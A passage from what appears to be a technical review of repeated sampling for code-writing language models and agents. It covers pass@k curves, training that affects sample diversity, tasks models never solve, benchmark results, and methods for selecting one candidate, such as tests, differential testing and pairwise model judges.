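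Li and colleagues also compared which files the attempts changed. For each pair of attempts, they divided the number of files that both edited by the number that at least one edited, so 1 means that both changed the same files. On the issues that the model never solved, the average was 0.84, and on 93 of these issues all the attempts that produced a patch changed exactly the same files. The attempts' sequences of actions were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.50.

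This overlap is weaker evidence of wasted effort than it may seem. It was even higher, at 0.92, on the issues the model always solved, because successful attempts converge on the files that need changing. Failed attempts may well have found the right file but written the wrong fix, and Li and colleagues caution that the overlap does not explain the failures. Some failures were unrelated to the model's ideas, since 348 of the 1,500 attempts crashed or timed out in the software that collected them.

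They also tested whether a less repetitive procedure would solve more issues. Their system studied the five earlier attempts at an issue, identified a point where another choice might help, and briefly tried two actions there before continuing with the more promising one. With five new attempts per issue, this method solved 98 issues, compared with 92 when the system had no earlier attempts to study and 88 with plain repeated sampling. Studying earlier attempts led to 16 more successful attempts than the version without them, and 13 of those came from the 51 mixed issues. On the issues that plain sampling had never solved, it added only three successful attempts and one solved issue.

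### Training that narrows or widens the variety

Training affects how much a model's samples vary. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* reported in 2024 that these instruction-tuned models often beat base models by a wide margin at pass@1, but that the lead shrank or reversed at large k. The likely explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a model to favour one good answer over a range of different ones.

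The paper also shows that pass@1 is a poor predictor of the gain from further samples. On recent contest problems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had almost the same pass@1, at 41.3% and 41.4%, but with 200 samples GPT-4o reached 60.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 only 53.2%. The researchers measured the variety of ideas by asking another model whether pairs of programs used the same idea, and this measure predicted the relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200 well. Their method, PlanSearch, has the model write down observations about a problem and build different plans from different combinations of them. It raised pass@200 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 55.6% to 77.0%, though each program took almost six times as many tokens. Pass@1 fell for several models, because spreading attempts over more ideas makes the most likely idea less frequent.

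In *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in training with tests, where a model writes several programs for a task and is rewarded for those that pass. They measured how similar the programs were with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that can recognize similar code despite changes such as renamed variables, and compared trained models with the originals on 2,745 combinations of model and task. Rewarding every correct program raised the average pass@1 by 9.5 points but made the programs more alike in 57% of comparisons, though the average change in similarity was small.

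A different reward credits a correct program only when all the others in its group fail, which directs training towards tasks where success is still rare. It raised pass@100 by 12.4 points, compared with 10.6 for the simpler reward, but raised pass@1 by only 4.5. It also made the programs less alike in 67% of comparisons.

Le Bronnec and colleagues also added an explicit reward for programs that differ from the rest of their group. Average gains were 16.4 points at pass@1, 19.7 at pass@10 and 17.3 at pass@100, the largest of the four methods at every k. Wider variety therefore does not have to lower the success rate on the first attempt. The large gain at pass@1 suggests that the reward also helped the models learn, perhaps by making them try more approaches during training. The experiments used models with four to eight billion parameters and short, self-contained programs. JPlag compares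 how programs are written, so two programs with the same flawed idea can still count as different. It is not yet known whether the method would help agents that work on whole repositories.

### Tasks the model cannot solve at all

Geometric decline and power laws both lead to 100% eventually, provided that every task has some chance of success. If the model cannot solve certain tasks at all, the curve levels off below that. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, split the unsolved share after k attempts into two parts:

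$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] = \Pr(p=0) + \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k \,;\, p>0\right]$$

As k grows, the share of tasks that the model can solve but has not solved yet shrinks to zero. The share that it has no chance of solving (p = 0), called blind spots, stays the same regardless of k. The ceiling on pass@k is therefore 1 − Pr(p = 0). Better selection cannot raise this ceiling, since even a perfect selector scores exactly pass@k.

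Blind spots are hard to detect from a few attempts. Suppose 10 of the 30 nearly impossible tasks in the 100-task example were completely impossible. Pass@10 would fall only from 69.7% to 68.7%, a difference too small to notice. At 100 attempts the gap would be over six points, and with more attempts the curve would level off at 90%.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt per task solved 67.0% of them, eight attempts solved 79.0% and sixteen solved 79.2%, so the last eight attempts per task, 4,000 runs in all, added one task. The researchers warn that a plateau does not measure how many tasks the model is unable to solve. If the model could solve each of the 105 tasks left after eight attempts once in a thousand tries, eight more attempts would also be expected to add about one task, but a thousand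 attempts would solve about two thirds of the 105. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the model solves the remaining tasks very rarely or never. This makes no difference to a developer limited to sixteen attempts, because more samples from this agent are not worth their cost in either case.

In practice, a success rate can be exactly zero, even though, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve everything with unlimited samples. Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether, an agent may reach its step limit before it can finish, and a task may depend on information that the model never receives.

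Errors in the benchmark can also limit the success rate. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell short of full coverage on a set of school mathematics problems because one of the official answers was wrong, so only a sample with the same wrong answer would have been marked correct. In the same study, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest programming problem in 10,000 samples each, probably because their training data contained less code. Gemma-2B, another small model, rose from a pass@1 of 0.02% on the same problems to 7.1% with more samples. A pass@1 close to zero therefore doesn't show whether more samples would help.

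Different models often fail in the same places, which limits how much switching models helps with a blind spot. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests each. No model completed 44 of these chains on the first attempt, and 19 of the 44 remained unsolved after eight attempts by every model. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found 429 simultaneous failures among 48 separately generated programs in three programming languages, where independence predicted about 115. Many pairs of programs from different agents failed in different ways, so a second model can still solve tasks that the first cannot, but fewer than their separate scores would suggest.

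## Measured gains on software tasks

How soon a success curve flattens depends on the model and the tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' agent gained only 0.2 points between its eighth and sixteenth attempts. On hard contest problems, an early version of Codex made two thirds of its measured gain after the hundredth sample. Most published results fall between these two, and they are hard to compare because researchers stopped at different numbers of attempts.

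### Results from 2021 to 2024

These models are far behind current ones, so what matters here is the shape of their curves.

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in Chen and colleagues' HumanEval set with one sample each. It solved 46.8% within ten samples and 72.3% within a hundred (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). The second to tenth samples added 18.0 points in total, an average of 2 each, and the next ninety added 25.5 points, an average of 0.28 each.

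Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a set of contest-style problems sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels, with up to 1,000 samples per problem. On the introductory problems, the score rose from 4.1% with one sample to 9.7% within five and 25.0% within 1,000. On the competition problems, it rose from 0.02% with one sample to 0.09% within five, 1.05% within 100 and 3.23% within 1,000. The first five samples therefore gave about a quarter of the total gain on the introductory problems, but only 2% of it on the competition problems. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, drew far more samples, and according to Brown and colleagues, its performance was still improving at a million per problem.

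Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real repositories that each need changes in a single file. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on every issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, 29.6% within five and 56% within 250. Counting runs on all issues, including those already solved, attempts two to five took about 29 runs for each newly solved issue, and attempts six to 250 took about 930.

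Faulty tests make some of these gains uncertain. On 34 of the 300 issues, the tests sometimes gave different verdicts on the same patch. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict, and the curve kept its shape when they removed the 34 issues. Faulty tests were harder to fix on CodeContests, the set of contest problems for which they drew 10,000 samples each. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. On such problems, extra samples help partly by giving the model more chances to match the expected output.

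*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness for repository work, reports success rates for one through six attempts. GPT-4 solved 17.9% of SWE-bench Lite on average in one attempt and 32.7% within six. The second through sixth attempts added 6.0, 3.5, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points. Each of the six runs solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues, but the set of solved issues changed a good deal from run to run.

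GPT-4 solved 31.3% of the issues within five attempts, close to DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 29.6%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved another 26% of the issues with 245 more attempts, so GPT-4's small gain from a sixth attempt is weak evidence that it was near its limit.

### Results from 2026

Researchers now test agents with much higher single-attempt success rates, but they rarely run them more than ten times per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* compares open models over ten runs on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for agent work, solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% within five. The larger Devstral-2 went from 63.5% to 76.2%.

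Changing the harness affected Devstral-2's success rate more than retrying did. At temperature 0, the model solved 63.8% of the tasks in one attempt with a minimal harness called nano-agent, but only 35.4% with another, R2E-Gym. Five attempts with R2E-Gym raised the rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain from retries in the study, but only to about 60%. Part of the gap between the harnesses may be due to their limits on tool calls, which were 100 per run for R2E-Gym and 500 for nano-agent.

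*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair security flaws inserted into open-source repositories. The agents received a description of the system and its threats but no hint of what the flaws were or where. A patch counted only if it blocked the attacks and kept the software working. Eleven agents, several based on leading models of autumn 2026, made four attempts at each of 250 tasks.

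Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, set 105 tasks in which an agent edits a program's code and also operates the running program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 three times on every task. They calculated pass@1 both from the first attempt alone and as the average over all three, and the choice changes the size of the gain. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 29 game tasks on its first attempt and 18 within three, a rise of 24 points. Measured from its three-attempt average of 50.6%, the rise is 11.5 points.

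All three models solved fewer game tasks on their first attempts (11, 3 and 5) than on their later ones (16.5, 7.5 and 9.5 on average). Chance alone would rarely produce this gap in all three models, so the conditions may have differed between the first run and the others. The table below uses the averages.

*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested whether models can write code for a particular version of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Qiskit's commands changed between versions, so code for one version often fails on another. Each model wrote three programs per task for 50 tasks in each of three versions. Many of the tests check only that the program returns the right type of object, so the scores may be too high.

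Three other studies also used repeated attempts. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) presents an agent that diagnoses a bug by running tests that reproduce it, and reports five runs on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer repository tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers auditing rather than software, but it gives a full curve up to eight attempts for Claude Opus 5.5. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole repositories without bug reports and counted how many known bugs the agents fixed. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, at a very high reasoning setting, ten times on the five repositories with the most bugs.

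The table gives scores in percent. The last column shows the share of the total measured gain reached by the second, third and fifth attempts, where it can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Tasks | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Other k | Share of gain by attempt 2 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | HumanEval | 28.8 | – | – | – | 46.8 (10), 72.3 (100) | – |
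| Codex 12B | APPS, introductory | 4.1 | – | – | 9.7 | 25.0 (1,000) | – / – / 26% |
| Codex 12B | APPS, competition | 0.02 | – | – | 0.09 | 3.2 (1,000) | – / – / 2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9 | – | – | 29.6 | 56 (250) | – / – / 34% |
| GPT-4, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 17.9 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 (6) | 40% / 64% / 91% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 | – | – | 52.9 | – | – |
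| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | – | – | 76.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-Doctor | SWE-bench Pro, 50 issues | 54.0 | – | – | 70.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CWE-bench | 67.1 | – | – | – | 79.2 (4) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | CWE-bench | 64.2 | – | – | – | 72.8 (4) | – |
| GLM 5.3 | CWE-bench | 42.0 | – | – | – | 63.6 (4) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA-SWE, web | 67.6 | 72.2 | 75.0 | – | – | 62% / 100% / – |
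| GPT-5.6 Sol | CUA-SWE, web | 52.8 | 57.4 | 58.3 | – | – | 83% / 100% / – |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA-SWE, games | 50.6 | 59.8 | 62.1 | – | – | 80% / 100% / – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CUA-SWE, games | 20.7 | 29.9 | 31.0 | – | – | 89% / 100% / – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Qiskit 2.0 | 85.3 | – | 88.0 | – | – | – |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Qiskit 2.0 | 24.7 | – | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | FinancialAuditBench | 69 | 79 | 82 | 85 | 87 (8) | 56% / 72% / 89% |
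| GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-sweep, 5 repositories | 1.6 | – | – | – | 4.1 (10) | – |

### How much of the gain comes early

The shares in the last column depend heavily on how many attempts each study measured. Each extra attempt adds no more than the one before, so the first j of K attempts must account for at least (j − 1)/(K − 1) of the measured gain. In a study with three attempts, the second always brings at least half. The 62% to 89% in the CUA-SWE rows are therefore weak evidence of what a tenth attempt would add.

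The longer curves can be compared by cutting them off at five attempts. GPT-4 with SWE-agent made 44% of its five-attempt gain by the second attempt and 70% by the third. GLM-5.1, in the five-run series by Li and colleagues, made 44% and 71%, although the two models are about two years apart and were tested on different issues. Claude Opus 5.5 improved faster on the auditing tasks, making a little over 60% of its gain by the second attempt and about 80% by the third.

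A strong agent's success rate is roughly flat after a few samples on tasks that it usually solves. Claude Opus 5.5's fourth attempt added two points on the auditing tasks, its fifth added one, and the next three together added two. The success rate of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' agent had also levelled off by the eighth attempt.

The claim that most of the gain comes within five samples is unproven for agents that solve between a third and a half of their tasks. DeepSWE-preview gained an average of 4.6 points from each of its four extra attempts, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* doesn't analyze more than five attempts. The claim is wrong for weak models on hard problems. Codex had barely started to improve on the APPS competition problems by the fifth sample. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 nearly doubled its SWE-bench Lite score within five attempts, but about two thirds of its measured gain came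 after that.

Small benchmarks also limit the precision of these curves. One task is worth 3.4 points in the CUA-SWE game set and 2 points in the SWE-Doctor and Qiskit sets. A 2.3-point gain from a third attempt in the game set is therefore less than one additional task on average.

### Do stronger models gain less?

CWE-bench gives the best comparison because eleven agents attempted the same tasks the same number of times. Agents that started lower mostly gained more. With three more attempts, the four leading agents, which started between 64% and 67%, gained 8.6 to 12.7 points, while the four that started between 42% and 46% gained 14.8 to 21.6 points.

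One explanation is that a strong model has fewer unsolved tasks left. For nine of the eleven agents, three more attempts solved 32% to 38% of the tasks that a single attempt missed, whether the agent's single-attempt success rate was 42% or 67%. Most of the difference in gains on this benchmark therefore comes from how many tasks were left to solve. SWE-Doctor and Devstral-2 each solved 35% of their missed tasks with four more attempts, which is in the same range.

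Extra attempts recover less than a third of missed tasks on harder sets, where many tasks may be too difficult for the model. GPT-4 solved 16% of the SWE-bench Lite issues it had missed when given four more attempts, and GLM-5.1 recovered 12% in Li and colleagues' series.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest exception on CWE-bench. It started within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 but recovered only 24% of the tasks it had missed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, and had mixed results on only 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Retries can help only on tasks with mixed results, so the more consistent agent gained less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had mixed results on 92 tasks, started 6.6 points behind Astra but overtook it within four attempts (73.6% against 72.8%).

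Some of this consistency may come from refusals. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure when the model's provider declined the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. If a filter blocks a task every time, the agent will fail it however often it tries. The researchers do not report how many attempts each agent lost this way.

The auditing results show the same thing without a full curve for every model. A second attempt helps when it passes and the first one failed. The probability of that is the probability that the second attempt passes, minus the probability that both pass:

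$$\text{pass@}2 - \text{pass@}1 = \text{pass@}1 - \text{pass}^2$$

Here pass² is pass^k at k = 2, not a square. *FinancialAuditBench* gives pass@1 and pass² for eleven models, so the gain from a second attempt follows by subtraction, give or take a point for rounding:

- GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both start at 44%, but Astra gains 15 points and Sol 11.
- Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash start at 28% or 29% and gain 12, 8 and 6 points.
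- Claude Fable 5.1 starts at 66% and gains 10, more than two of the three weakest models.

A model's score on one attempt is a poor guide here to how much it gains from more attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 18% of the tasks in every one of eight attempts, which is most of what it solves in a single attempt, so a second attempt rarely changes its result. GPT-6 Astra is consistent on CWE-bench but among the less consistent agents on auditing, so consistency depends on the tasks as well as the model.

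Drawing three samples instead of one raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by only 2.7 points on each of two Qiskit versions. On version 2.0 it rose from 85.3% to 88.0%, and there was little left to gain. On version 1.3 it started at 43.3%, so lack of room does not easily explain the small gain. Kimi K2 started at 42.0% on the same version and gained 12 points. Rasyidi and Faiz found that the stronger models' failures more often came from outdated commands, while the weaker models tended to import parts of the toolkit that did not exist in that version. A model that has learned an outdated command will probably write it in every sample, so all three would fail in the same way.

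Among weak models, the relationship can be reversed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval, Codex models with higher success rates on one sample gained more percentage points from drawing 100. The 12-million-parameter version rose from 2.0% to 8.6%, the 300-million version from 13.2% to 36.3% and the 12-billion version from 28.8% to 72.3%. The smallest model failed most problems almost every time, so extra samples could help on only a few tasks. Gains in percentage points are small for models that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, and largest somewhere in between.

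### Tasks on which gains continue

The SWE-sweep results are the nearest current equivalent of Codex on competition problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model Lieret and colleagues tested, fixed only 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs in one run per repository. Most of the difficulty is in finding the bugs. On 20 of the repositories, Sol's score rose from 4.8% to 75.3% when the researchers added the original bug reports to the prompt.

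An agent that searches a large repository looks at only part of it, so another run can find bugs that earlier runs missed. Across ten independent runs, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 4.1% of the bugs, compared with 1.6% in the first run. Lieret and colleagues report diminishing gains here too, but ten runs multiplied the score by 2.5, whereas four runs multiplied Claude Opus 5.5's CWE-bench score by less than 1.2. At its default reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed far fewer bugs to begin with, and the extra runs added almost nothing.

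The 4.1% includes every bug that at least one of the ten patches fixes, so a developer would still have to merge the patches before using them. For more than half of the bugs, the reference fix changes the same file as another bug's fix, though usually in a different place. Lieret and colleagues also ran ten agents in a row, each starting from the previous one's patch. This produced a single patch but fixed only 3.5% of the bugs. Across the runs of four models, agents broke 28 of their own bug fixes, which had passed the tests earlier in the run but failed at the end.

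Switching models is another way to solve more tasks when further attempts by one agent add few new solutions. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks within four attempts. Only 159 tasks were common to all three, and together they solved 226. That total took twelve attempts per task, and nobody ran one agent twelve times for comparison. To match it, Claude Opus 5.5 would have needed to solve more than half of its 52 remaining tasks in eight more attempts. Its second to fourth attempts had solved only about a third of the tasks it missed on the first.

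## Choosing one candidate from several

Pass@k measures the success rate with a perfect selector, but a user receives only one answer. The user's gain from extra samples therefore depends on how well a real selector picks.

### The share of the gain that a selector recovers

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure a selector by how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{selected score} - \text{pass@}1}{\text{oracle score} - \text{pass@}1}$$

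Random picking recovers nothing on average, and a perfect selector recovers 100%. The share is negative for a selector that does worse than random.

Their GPT-5.4 nano agent solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one run and 79.0% within eight, and their selector delivered a passing patch for 76.4% of the tasks:

$$\frac{76.4 - 67.0}{79.0 - 67.0} = \frac{9.4}{12.0} = 78.3\%$$

The share depends a little on the baseline. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, and using the 68.4% average of the eight runs in the pool instead would make the share about 75%. Readers can calculate the share only if a paper reports results for both random and oracle selection, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) does alongside its own method for picking one of 16 patches.

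The selector left 118 tasks unsolved. On 105 of them, none of the eight patches passed the hidden tests, so no selector could have helped. On the other 13, the selector chose a wrong patch, so better selection from this pool could add at most 2.6 points.

### The model's own probabilities

The selector that requires the least computation uses the token probabilities the model has already computed. It averages their logarithms over each program and picks the program with the highest average.

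In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested choosing among samples by the probability the model gave them, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. One sample solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100 solved 44.5%, and an oracle that picked a correct sample whenever there was one would have solved 77.5%. Choosing by average log-probability therefore gained 6.8 of a possible 39.8 points, or 17%. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, which favours short programs.

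Probability is a weak signal because it reflects how typical a program looks. A common mistake looks typical too.

### Tests the user has, and tests the model writes

A user who already has some tests can run every candidate and keep one that passes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried this on 258 LiveCodeBench problems, with five candidates each from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A single candidate solved 70.2% of the problems, and the oracle score was 81.0%. Filtering by the example tests published with each problem gave 75.2%. Their selector, which uses a model to judge the programs, also reached 75.2%.

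Choosing a candidate is almost trivial when a program can fully check each one. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program can verify any plan. Using this program to choose among five candidate plans per puzzle raised the success rate from 59.5% to 99.0%.

Often no tests exist yet because the user is asking for new code, but the model can write tests as well as programs. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had models write ten programs and ten test suites for each task, ran every program on every suite, and compared several rules for choosing one program. One rule picks the program that passes the most tests. Another picks the program whose passes and failures agree best with those of the other programs. A third, based on an earlier method called CodeT, multiplies the two measures.

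Each rule has a strict and a graded version. For rules that count passes, the strict version credits a program only for suites it passes completely, while the graded version credits the fraction of tests passed. For rules that measure agreement, the strict version requires identical results on every test. The table shows the percentage of 143 Qiskit quantum programming tasks that the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved under each rule. Picking a program at random solved 42.0%.

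| Rule | Strict | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between programs | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Passing model-written tests | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Both multiplied (CodeT) | 51.3 | 54.1 |

Graded rules do better than strict ones with tests because models write faulty tests. If one test in a suite of ten expects the wrong answer, a correct program passes nine, so it gets 90% credit for that suite under a graded rule and none under a strict one. Menet and colleagues also prove that, with m test suites, a graded estimate of how similarly two programs behave has a signal-to-noise ratio at least m² times that of a strict one.

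Model-written tests help less when the request leaves the expected behaviour open, because a model that misreads the request can make the same mistake in its tests. On BigCodeBenchHard, a set of tasks that use many external libraries, GPT-OSS-120B solved 37.2% with a random pick and 38.2% with the graded CodeT rule. Menet and colleagues let a Qwen3 model revise its programs using either its own tests or the official ones. Scores with the official tests were 31 points higher on BigCodeBenchHard, 16 points higher on the Qiskit tasks, and almost the same on a set of LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs.

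### Agreement between running programs

We can also compare candidate programs without knowing the expected answers. If most candidates return the same output for an input, those that return something else are more likely to be wrong. Software testers have long used this idea, called differential testing, to find bugs in compilers and databases.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* describes DiffCodeGen, a system that draws N programs for a task and picks one as a reference. A fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of inputs, runs the reference for one minute and saves the inputs that reach new parts of the reference's code. DiffCodeGen then runs all N programs on the saved inputs.

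The distance between two programs is the fraction of inputs on which their results differ. For a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, suppose the fuzzer saved the inputs 0 to 9. Two correct versions have a distance of 0. A faulty version that stops one number short matches them only on the input 0, so its distance from each is 0.9. DiffCodeGen sorts the programs into two groups by distance and returns the program in the larger group with the smallest total distance to the others in that group. Choosing takes no further model calls, except one when a standalone function needs a small program to feed it inputs.

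The experiment with GPT-4.1 nano on LiveCodeBench shows how the delivered score grows with N:

| Candidates (N) | Problems solved | Gain per added candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | – |
| 4 | 51.9% | 1.5 points |
| 8 | 53.8% | 0.5 points |
| 18 | 54.4% | 0.06 points |

Going from 8 to 18 candidates added 0.6 points. This gain may be noise, because one model's scores varied by up to 0.9 points across three runs with N = 18 on another set of LiveCodeBench problems.

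The gain also depends on the problems. On that other set, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4.1 nano's score by only 1.5 points, from 44.6% to 46.1%, but raised the larger GPT-4.1 mini's by 5.7 points. DiffCodeGen scored higher than a vote based on model-written tests with six of the seven models, and lower with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder (47.9% against 50.8%).

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, where voting is simple because the answers are short. The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct is correct on 27% of attempts at a set of 128 problems. With many samples, the correct answer appears at least once for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer is correct for only about 43%. Voting therefore recovers less than a quarter of the possible gain. More samples do not fix this, because they only make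 it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

### Comparing patches in pairs

Patches to a large repository are harder to run on random inputs, so some selectors have a model read them instead. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector works in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.4 nano reads the bug report and a single patch and judges whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else. It judges each patch five times, and the selector drops any patch that never gets a yes.

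In the second stage, the model compares the remaining patches two at a time. It first states the likely cause of the bug, then lists each patch's changes and checks whether they would fix that cause. Its instructions are to prefer the smaller fix and ignore apparent thoroughness. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so the selector shows each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same patch wins both times. The selector returns the patch with the most wins.

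Pairwise comparison separates candidates that score equally when judged one at a time. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with eight candidate answers each, judging answers individually produced a tie for the top score on 93% of problems. Individual judging solved 62.8% of problems, and pairwise comparison solved 75.5%.

*V1* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework, where a bug report asked for a correction to the format shown in an error message. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the patches separately, its top-ranked patch only added a help text to the form. When it compared them in pairs, its top-ranked patch corrected the message. The paper notes that separate scoring does better in other cases.

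Most of the benefit came from the comparisons. Without the first stage, the selector solved 75.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Dropping patches without a single yes vote raised this to 76.4%, a difference of three tasks. Requiring all five votes to be yes gave only 76.0%, because some good patches got a no vote. A knockout tournament, in which a patch is eliminated after one loss, solved 74.6%.

Asking the same question more often helped very little. With one vote per pair, the selector solved 75.5% of the tasks, with three 76.2%, and with fifteen 75.9%. In theory, repetition should turn a weak judge into a strong one. If a judge prefers the correct patch with probability 1/2 + σ and its votes are independent, the chance that a majority of r votes gets the pair wrong is at most

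$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

Repeated votes from one model are not independent, since a patch that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar also proves that, when there are many candidates, a majority vote improves the final choice only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of wrong ones.

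Giving the judge better information helped more than adding votes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the same eight patches per task from Qwen3.6-27B throughout and changed only what the judge could read. When it saw only the bug report and two patches, one correct and one wrong, it called 32% of the pairs ties and chose correctly in 56% of the rest. With access to the repository, it called almost the same share ties and chose correctly in 63% of the rest. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, against an oracle score of 79.2%.

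The paper reports this as a rise in recovery from 24% to 40%. Those figures imply a baseline of about 63.2%, but the paper gives the average of the eight runs as 66.4%. Measured from that average, recovery would have risen from about 5% to 25%. The improvement is 13 tasks with either baseline.

The share that the same method recovers varies widely between models. The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with eight patches per task, using only pairwise comparisons with three votes. The last column gives the score from picking the patch whose text is most similar to the others, which requires no further generation.

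| Model that wrote the patches | Average run | Selected | Oracle | Recovery | Most similar patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% | 62.6% |

For Gemma, the free rule beat the model-based selector. Picking the shortest patch also worked well for Gemma (62.8%) but poorly for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (29.4%), so a simple rule needs testing on each model's patches before use. On CommonGen, where a model must write a sentence that contains certain words, selection through comparisons lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

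Choosing the right patch is also hard when the patches come from different models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch per SWE-bench Verified task from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and 84.4% of tasks were solved by at least one of them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between the patches, the score was 78.2%. That recovers 25% of the gap between the average and 84.4%, and is 1.4 points, or seven tasks, better than Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

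### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A selector that relies on tests will sometimes choose a wrong program because the tests miss its mistake. In one HumanEval problem, a function has to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a version that also converts each number to a whole number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so this version passed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how false positives, incorrect programs that pass the tests, limit repeated sampling. They drew 200 samples per HumanEval problem from each model and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems, and assumed that programs passing all of these tests were correct.

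For each number of attempts K up to 200, a simulated user took the first program that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the scenario. If none of the K programs passed, the score was 0. Scores were averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. The scoring did not count computing time, so only false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests, could limit the useful number of attempts.

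Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. When accepting a buggy program did four times as much harm as a working program did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero, because even one attempt was expected to do more harm than good. For Code Llama, the false positive rate rose slowly with more attempts, and the best number was much higher when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

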